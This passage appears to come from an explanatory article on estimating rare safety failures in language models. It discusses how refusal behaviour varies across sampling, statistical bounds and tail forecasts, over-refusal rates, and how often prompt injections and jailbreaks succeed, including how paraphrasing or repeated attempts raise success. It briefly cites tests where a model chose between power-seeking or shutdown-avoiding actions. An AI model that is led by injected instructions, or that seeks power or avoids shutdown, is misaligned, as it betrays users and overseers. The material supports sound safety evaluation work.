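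At a fixed temperature, the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds was as follows:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Labels changed even at temperature zero, partly because of numerical differences between runs and an inconsistent judge. At higher temperatures, sampling adds much more variation.

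The headline range overstates how often a request gets a safe answer or a harmful one by chance, because it also counts changes from refusal to a partial answer. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label. That falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

The least stable requests were mostly for copyrighted text. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. In a rough sort by keyword, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from requests where the models had no clear rule to follow, so it is weaker evidence of how often models break a firm rule.

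A higher temperature also didn't make the models comply more. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, where it occurred in 3.0% of responses, though Larsen suspects that some of those responses were too incoherent to be useful.

Some of the variation came from the judge, Claude. Llama 3.1 70B also labelled the responses of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of requests whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. In nine cases at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to a request, but Claude did not give all five the same label.

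Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tried to isolate this effect in tests on five open models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the measured failure rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's temperature at zero, it didn't fall at all, so the judge's sampling caused the entire drop. Their evaluation set had only ten prompts, and the ten-verdict rule is strict: a response that the judge calls harmful 93% of the time would be counted as harmful only 48% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't prove that single verdicts overstate the failure rate on average, but it shows how much a reported rate can depend on the judge's settings.

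Twenty responses are also too few to detect rare failures. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request in Larsen's data, 454 produced full compliance at least once. For these, the median expected number of attempts to get the first full compliance was two, or a failure rate of about 50%. The other 87% of combinations never produced full compliance, but a model that fails on a request 1% of the time still has an 82% chance of producing 20 responses without a failure.

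Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for much rarer failures in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, they drew 10,000 responses at temperature 1, with no jailbreak, and compared the results with a single greedy response.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
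|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors matter more here because each request is sampled 10,000 times, and the judge could misclassify any of those samples. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even for a model that always refused. For Olmo-3-7B, however, only 17.9% of requests appeared to fail. If such errors were equally common for all five models, they could explain apparent failures on at most 17.9% of requests for any model, and the figure for Llama-3.1-8B is far higher.

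These are all small open models, and Larsen notes that larger or closed ones could be either more stable or less stable. Comparable published tests of frontier models seem scarce. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) examined refusals in OpenAI's closed GPT-4-series models, but it varied the wording of the prompts rather than sampling repeated responses to the same prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites Larsen's work and calls instability a structural property of deployed models, but Larsen's results can't establish that for the largest systems.

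### Many requests and the limits of a clean test

Suppose that each of $n$ independent requests fails with probability $p$. All of them succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% after 100,000 requests, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. Angell and colleagues use the example of a million requests a day and approximate this chance by $np$, which gives 1, but the approximation holds only when $np$ is small. A million requests a day would produce one failure a day on average, but about 37% of days would have none and 26% would have two or more.

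The same formula limits what a developer can learn from a test with no failures. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ clean results is usually taken to be the one at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten thousand samples with no failures put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion requests would produce 300,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show it. To lower the bound to one in a billion, a developer would need three billion samples with no failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

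The bound of $3/n$ assumes that the judge detects every failure and that the test requests are independent draws from the traffic the model will receive. If the judge misses half the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

Drawing many responses from a few prompts can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a developer draws 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and sees no failures. The 10,000 clean responses show that failures are rare on those 100 prompts. But some prompts in ordinary traffic may make the model fail every time. The test had only 100 chances to include one, so such prompts could still make up about 3% of traffic.

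### Why the average can mislead

Two models can have the same average failure rate on single attempts but very different failure rates over repeated attempts. In the table below, every model fails on 0.1% of single attempts. The other columns give the success rate within $k$ attempts, the share of queries on which at least one of $k$ attempts makes the model fail.

| How failures are distributed | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
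|---|---|---|---|
| Every query fails 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 query in 100 fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 query in 1,000 always fails, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For a given average failure rate, the expected number of queries that fail at least once over repeated samples is highest when every query is equally likely to fail. When failures are concentrated on some queries, more of them are repeats on queries that have already failed. Putting the average rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ therefore gives an upper limit on the share of queries expected to fail at least once in $k$ samples.

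A tester can distinguish these three models only by asking the same queries more than once. If the tester draws 1,000 different queries at random and asks each one once, every model has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### Measuring the risk of a single query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one fixed query produces a given behaviour in one sample its elicitation probability. It is the term $P(\text{failure} \mid x)$ in the formula for the residual failure rate. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, two quantities describe the risk of sending all of them:

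$$\text{worst-query risk} = \max_i p_i, \qquad \text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The worst-query risk is the highest chance of failure for any single query. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each query receives one response, and it can be much higher. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and the aggregate risk is 63%.

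Estimating an elicitation probability of one in a million by plain sampling takes millions of responses per query. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal state that makes harmful answers more common, draw responses from this version, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely it was under the original:

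$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels response $y_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it once in 50,000 responses, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. In tests, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

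The method needs access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. It also works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original also fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never samples, the estimate will usually be too low.

Because the new estimates took less compute, the team could check how much a query's wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. The highest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, but plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced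 harmful answers within fewer draws. Rewording a request can therefore change the odds of a harmful answer far more than repeating it.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A developer may be able to measure the elicitation probabilities of a thousand queries but want to know the highest among a hundred thousand. Jones and colleagues propose the Gumbel-tail method, which estimates it by extrapolating from the highest measured values. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the distribution of the largest value in a random sample approaches as the sample grows, under fairly general conditions.

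1. Measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each of $m$ test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. A probability of one in a million scores about −2.6, and a probability of one half about 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest gets an estimated rarity of $1/(m+1)$, the next $2/(m+1)$, and so on.
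4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the rarity on the other.
5. Extend the line to the rarity that matters in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

In symbols, let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For high scores, the method assumes that

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$. Substituting this into the line gives

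$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues print this result with $\log n - b$, which doesn't follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with $\log n + b$. Inverting the score's definition converts $Q(n)$ to the probability $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$. The negative logarithm of that probability is proportional to $n^{1/a}$, so it shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

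If the ten points lie on a line with $a = -3.32$ and $b = -14.56$, every tenfold increase in queries halves the negative logarithm.

| Number of queries | Negative log of the highest elicitation probability | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly find no failure, yet the worst query in a deployment of a million queries would fail more than a quarter of the time. The sign of $b$ matters here, because with a minus sign the formula would give 99.8% for 1,000 queries instead of the line's value of 0.0045%.

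### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each substance. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the behaviour's highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum. In most of these tests, the behaviour was one fixed sentence containing harmful information. The probability of a fixed sentence is easy to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of conveying the same information.

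For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk, compared with 72% in the broader set of tests. The average error across all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

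The method's forecasts tended to be too pessimistic, and only 34% fell below the true value. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to the third step. On a logarithmic scale, the highest scores in a sample are on average somewhat rarer than the method assumes, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high.

Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In these tests, the aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

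The team ran a smaller test with a more realistic measure of failure. They drew 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts missed the true worst-query risk by 17 percentage points on average, and were right about whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

Another test used queries from users with no bad intent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and chose between two actions, one of which sought power or avoided shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the model had not favoured the bad option under any instructions in the test sample.

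All the models in the study date from 2024. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, a case the forecasts don't cover.

### When the tail holds a surprise

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the same forecast to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The failure was a response that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast for Qwen3-0.6B from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among 2,050 other prompts.

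These forecasts erred in a more worrying direction than those in Jones and colleagues' tests, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The prompts may explain the difference. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated all the queries from a single instruction, so the queries probably resembled one another. Real users send a mixture of requests, and a rare kind may account for most of the risk.

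Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply when it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has only about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but a deployment that receives ten billion prompts would include about a hundred. If the ordinary prompts contain no information about the rare kind, no method of extrapolation can predict the rare kind from them. Even if no such separate kind exists, a forecast can be wrong because the true relationship may curve away from the fitted line.

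Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but their test doesn't address this problem. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had several paraphrases in the evaluation set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding more precise estimates for individual queries into the forecast of Jones and colleagues. That would reduce the noise in the ten points but wouldn't add the missing kinds of query.

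Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and used the forecast error as the training loss. In an artificial game where a model must never reveal a password, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on new prompts, compared with less than sixfold for training that only lowered the risk. If safety training lowers every score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, so a model can become safer on average while its worst failures remain just as hard to predict.

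### How risk grows with repeated attempts

The Gumbel-tail method forecasts failures as the number of different queries grows. Other work holds the set of queries fixed and estimates how many will fail at least once as attempts per query increase.

For one query with elicitation probability $\theta$, the chance of no failure in $N$ attempts is $(1-\theta)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this pattern for individual prompts in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on several commercial models. Averaged over all prompts, however, the chance of no failure fell much more slowly, as a power law. Queries with moderate probabilities produce a failure early, so those that remain are increasingly the ones that almost never do. The paper proved that a power law appears when the distribution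 of $\theta$ across queries has a particular form near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt produced a failure within the number of attempts allowed. Without a group of resistant queries, its average chance of no failure fell faster than a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. They assume that the elicitation probabilities of the queries follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

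$$f(\theta) \propto \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the curve, and this $\beta$ has no connection with the penalty weight in RLHF. Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$ over the distribution gives the share of queries that have not yet failed after $N$ attempts. For large $N$, the success rate within $N$ attempts is then approximately

$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha}, \qquad C = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}$$

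where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how many queries have probabilities close to zero. When it is small there are many of them, and further attempts make slow progress. Doubling the number of attempts multiplies the share of surviving queries by $2^{-\alpha}$. If half of the queries have failed after 100 attempts, the law gives these results:

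| Exponent α | Failed after 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 10 million |

Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

To use the law, they make $n$ attempts on each query, fit $\alpha$ to the number of successes, and extrapolate from the observed rate:

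$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \big(1-\text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The forecasting method was tested on 159 harmful requests, with three ways of generating attempts, two target models and two judges. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts per request, made from only 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as its true probability, so it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts can never succeed. Its forecasts were off by 12.04 points. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 75.2%, the new forecast was 74.3% and the simpler one was 63.4%.

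Switching judges sometimes changed the measured rate by more than the forecast's error. For one combination of method and model, the measured rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. The fitted exponent depends on the set of requests, the method of generating attempts and the judge, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. The formula also assumes that attempts on a request are independent, but a person who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner.

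A Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the law predicts a success rate that approaches 100% as attempts increase, whatever data it is fitted to. If 5% of the requests could never succeed, the true curve would level off at 95%. A hundred attempts per request couldn't reveal this, because a request that succeeds once in a million attempts would almost always look the same as one that never does.

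## What failure rates do current frontier models still show?

Companies usually publish test results for a new frontier model in a document called a system card. Recent cards suggest that failures have become uncommon but still occur. In Anthropic's tests, recent Claude models without filters helped with about 3% of plainly harmful requests. Success rates for prompt injection vary far more, from 0.2% of attempts in one test of Claude Opus 5 to 31.5% in a different test of its predecessor.

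Only some published failure rates describe the model itself. Commercial products usually add a system prompt, background instructions that the model reads before the conversation. Many also add filters, separate programs that block some inputs, outputs or actions. A rate measured with a system prompt still describes the model's output distribution, but for a different input $x$. A rate measured with filters describes the whole product, and it can be low even if the model itself fails often.

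### Harmful requests and wrongful refusals

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and has since released Opus 5.5. In the tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, testers sent the model single harmful prompts from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, and counted the responses that helped with the harm. They also sent harmless prompts from the same sensitive areas and counted how many the model refused, which are called over-refusals. The production filters were off throughout.

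| Model | Harmful help, no system prompt | Harmful help, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not available | 0.03% | not available |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Opus 5 helped with more harmful requests than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but wrongly refused about a quarter as many harmless ones. A developer can always reduce harmful help by making a model refuse more often. So if one of these error rates falls while the other rises, the model hasn't necessarily become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

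The system prompt on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, shifts the same balance. Opus 5 helped with harmful requests 60% less often there and wrongly refused harmless ones about five times as often. If users sent 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects and 1% were harmful, Opus 5 without the system prompt would help with about 37 harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 89 harmless ones. At the Claude.ai rates, it would help with about 15 and wrongly refuse about 465. Part of the difference may come from reasoning, because Opus 5 always reasons before answering on Claude.ai, whereas the other figures are averages over tests with reasoning on and off.

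Most of the gap between Opus 5 and the other models came from questions about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where Opus 5 sometimes gave more practical detail than a harm-reduction answer needed. Many of these failures are matters of degree. Opus 5 gave no harmful responses to single requests about child safety or to 300 prompts about election abuses. With a sample of 300, the true rate for such election prompts could still be as high as 1%.

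NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly more than 99% of the time to requests that hid a harmful purpose behind a respectable one. The newer Opus 5 scored lower on plain requests, which should be easier to refuse. This is probably because the two test sets differ in subject and in what counts as harmful. Disguise does seem to make refusal harder, since Anthropic's own reviewers found that Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests that looked harmless on the surface.

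### Longer conversations and tasks with tools

Anthropic also tested whole conversations, in which another Claude model played a user who had a harmful aim or was at risk. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The comparison below between single responses and conversations is rough, because a single response passed if it didn't facilitate harm, while conversations had different grading criteria for each subject.

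| Subject (Opus 5) | Single requests failed, no system prompt | Conversations failed, no system prompt | Conversations failed, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 0% | 14% | 1% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.72% | 31% | 10% |
| Election integrity | 0% | 9% | 9% |

More replies alone should produce some increase. If each reply had an independent 1.5% chance of being inappropriate, 14% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. But the simulated users also adapted to what the model had said, so later replies probably carried more risk than earlier ones. The samples were also small, so the 31% has a margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points.

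Single-message tests are also a poor guide to how other developers' models behave in conversations. Cisco tested 15 models and found that the share of successful attacks rose from 2.74% with one message to 24.68% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the share fell by almost 35 percentage points. Switching reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 points.

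Models also fail to refuse some harmful requests when they work as agents. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and ran each ten times with the tool's usual system prompt but no additional safeguards. Opus 5 refused in 89.0% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 92.4%. On 61 sensitive but permitted requests, however, Opus 5 succeeded in 99.8% of runs and Sonnet 5 in only 91.6%. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in the card for Sonnet 5, saying that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

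The average doesn't show whether the remaining 11% of Opus 5 runs came from a few requests that the model always accepted or from occasional lapses on many requests.

Anthropic also gave the models tools for operating a computer and set them 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting information on private individuals. Without mitigations, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.7% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on plain chat requests.

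### Prompt injection

Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection on a benchmark that it built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes for AI security, and other developers. In each of its 28 scenarios, an agent reads material with hidden instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking private data or making a payment. The builders took the attacks from a public competition and kept 1,130 that worked against several models.

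The results give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. Anthropic tested Claude models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
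| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Among the other models, the 15-attempt rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

These figures come from a fixed set of attacks that participants wrote against earlier models. A new model can resist every attack in such a set and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security".

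OpenAI's recent results also depend on where hostile instructions appear. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of instructions hidden in outside material. The failure rate is nearly 300 times higher for hidden instructions, the kind of attack agents encounter when they read web pages and email. The exact figures warrant some caution because they come from a second-hand account on a trade news site.

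### Failures cluster in particular cases

In every row of the benchmark table, 15 attempts succeeded less often than 15 independent attempts would have. The gap grows with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

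The reported figures closely fit a simple mixture in which 63% of cases fail on 7.5% of attempts and the other 37% never fail. Under this mixture, 4.7% of cases fail at least once in 1 attempt, 34.1% in 10 and 63.0% in 100. Other mixtures would also fit, and 100 attempts can't show whether the resistant cases would never fail.

The meaning of the 7.5% figure depends on what counts as an attempt. If each attempt repeats the same text, 7.5% is an elicitation probability, and chance in sampling determines which attempts succeed. If each attempt uses a different attack, 7.5% may be the share of attacks that work, and those might work every time. The failures are concentrated in both cases, but greedy decoding would make repeated attempts pointless only in the first.

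For Opus 5, Anthropic reports the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attackers were adaptive. For programming and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results, with 200 attempts per scenario. Professional testers supplied the attacks on web browsing, with 10 attempts per scenario. The table gives results without safeguards and with reasoning on. The last column assumes that every attempt in a test had the same independent chance of success.

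| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Programming | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
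| Browsing | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 12 |

The computer-use result for Opus 5 is the most extreme. Of 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, 15 succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the others, so the average of 0.54% doesn't match the observed rate in any scenario. 200 failed attempts also don't prove that a scenario is safe, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.5%.

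In browsing, about 43% of the attempts on the 11 vulnerable scenarios succeeded against Opus 5. The 12 successful attempts against Sonnet 5 were spread across 9 scenarios, close to what random failures would produce, although 12 is too few to conclude much. Some models' remaining failures therefore seem to be mostly weaknesses in particular situations, while others' are closer to occasional random failures. An attacker who finds a weak scenario needs only a few attempts, but a developer who finds it first has a specific problem to fix.

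Anthropic points out that these tests favour the attacker. A real attacker usually can't practise on the exact system and may be noticed after repeated attempts. The rates are therefore closer to measuring what a well-resourced attacker could achieve than to predicting how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

### The same model with safeguards on

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relies mainly on a test in which no attacks succeeded across 129 browsing scenarios. That test included auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for browsing, which checks the material the model reads and blocks actions that look dangerous. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

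| Model, browsing with reasoning on | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |

Without auto mode, the four models' failure rates differ by a factor of more than 30, but with it all four are at or near zero. The last column alone therefore doesn't show that the weights of Mythos 5 gave little protection here. Failures cluster by scenario, so the 129 scenarios are a better count of the evidence than the 1,290 attempts. With no failures in 129 scenarios, about 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable.

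Lighter safeguards have a smaller effect. In the programming test, probes that only inspect incoming material reduced the rate for Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of vulnerable scenarios from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, the rate barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That increase is probably noise, because the events are rare, but the Mythos 5 figures show little evidence of protection.

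The setting can matter as much as the safeguards. VentureBeat reports from the card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, that attacks in a restricted programming environment never succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. These last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the later card, so they are probably the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. If so, one scenario changes the rate by about seven percentage points.

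In an informal public test of Opus 4.6, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant to reveal a secret, and none succeeded (Willison, 2026). The assistant had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of something in an email. If the attempts were independent, this result would put the success rate below 0.05%, but many participants probably tried similar things, and few would have had the skill or patience of an optimised attacker. The result is compatible with the 17.8% because the task, instructions and attackers were different.

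Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack the cyber misuse filters on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. One firm spent about 100 hours and completed one of the sample tasks, using an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none in 150 attempts per task. These results are encouraging for the product, but they don't measure how often the model would have complied with the filters off.

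### Tests that developers do not run

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card itself. A developer that chooses the requests, the attackers and the grading method can get flattering results without being dishonest, for instance by testing most thoroughly the problems it has already worked on. The cards also differ in structure. Anthropic reports results on harmful requests by policy area, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks and jailbreaks over several turns. Outside tests have the advantage of using the same questions for every company's models.

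Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released as late as November 2026. Among other things, it measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The benchmark measures how well safeguards hold, so these figures shouldn't be read as failure rates for the model weights alone. They are still well above zero, even though developers have strong reasons to prevent every failure on this subject. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, these safeguards also weaken under sustained pressure.

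iAfrica reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. The tracker now uses a second version of the injection benchmark, so Argon's 2.3% can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's card. The spread from 2% to 94% within one test shows that the general training method does not determine the failure rate. Developers' choices of data, effort and safeguards evidently matter a great deal.

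Developers use Gray Swan's tools and publish its results, so it is not fully independent of them. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings.

It also runs competitions in which people attack anonymous models. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and produced 157,308 successful breaks, or 2.8% of messages. The rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

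Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, succeeded even once. The average participant sent over 1,200 messages, and at a success rate of 2.8% per message, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have succeeded. Some of the gap must be due to people who gave up after a few messages, but skill surely explains part of it. If so, failures cluster by attacker as well as by scenario, and a rate averaged over all participants is a poor measure of the danger from the most skilled attackers.

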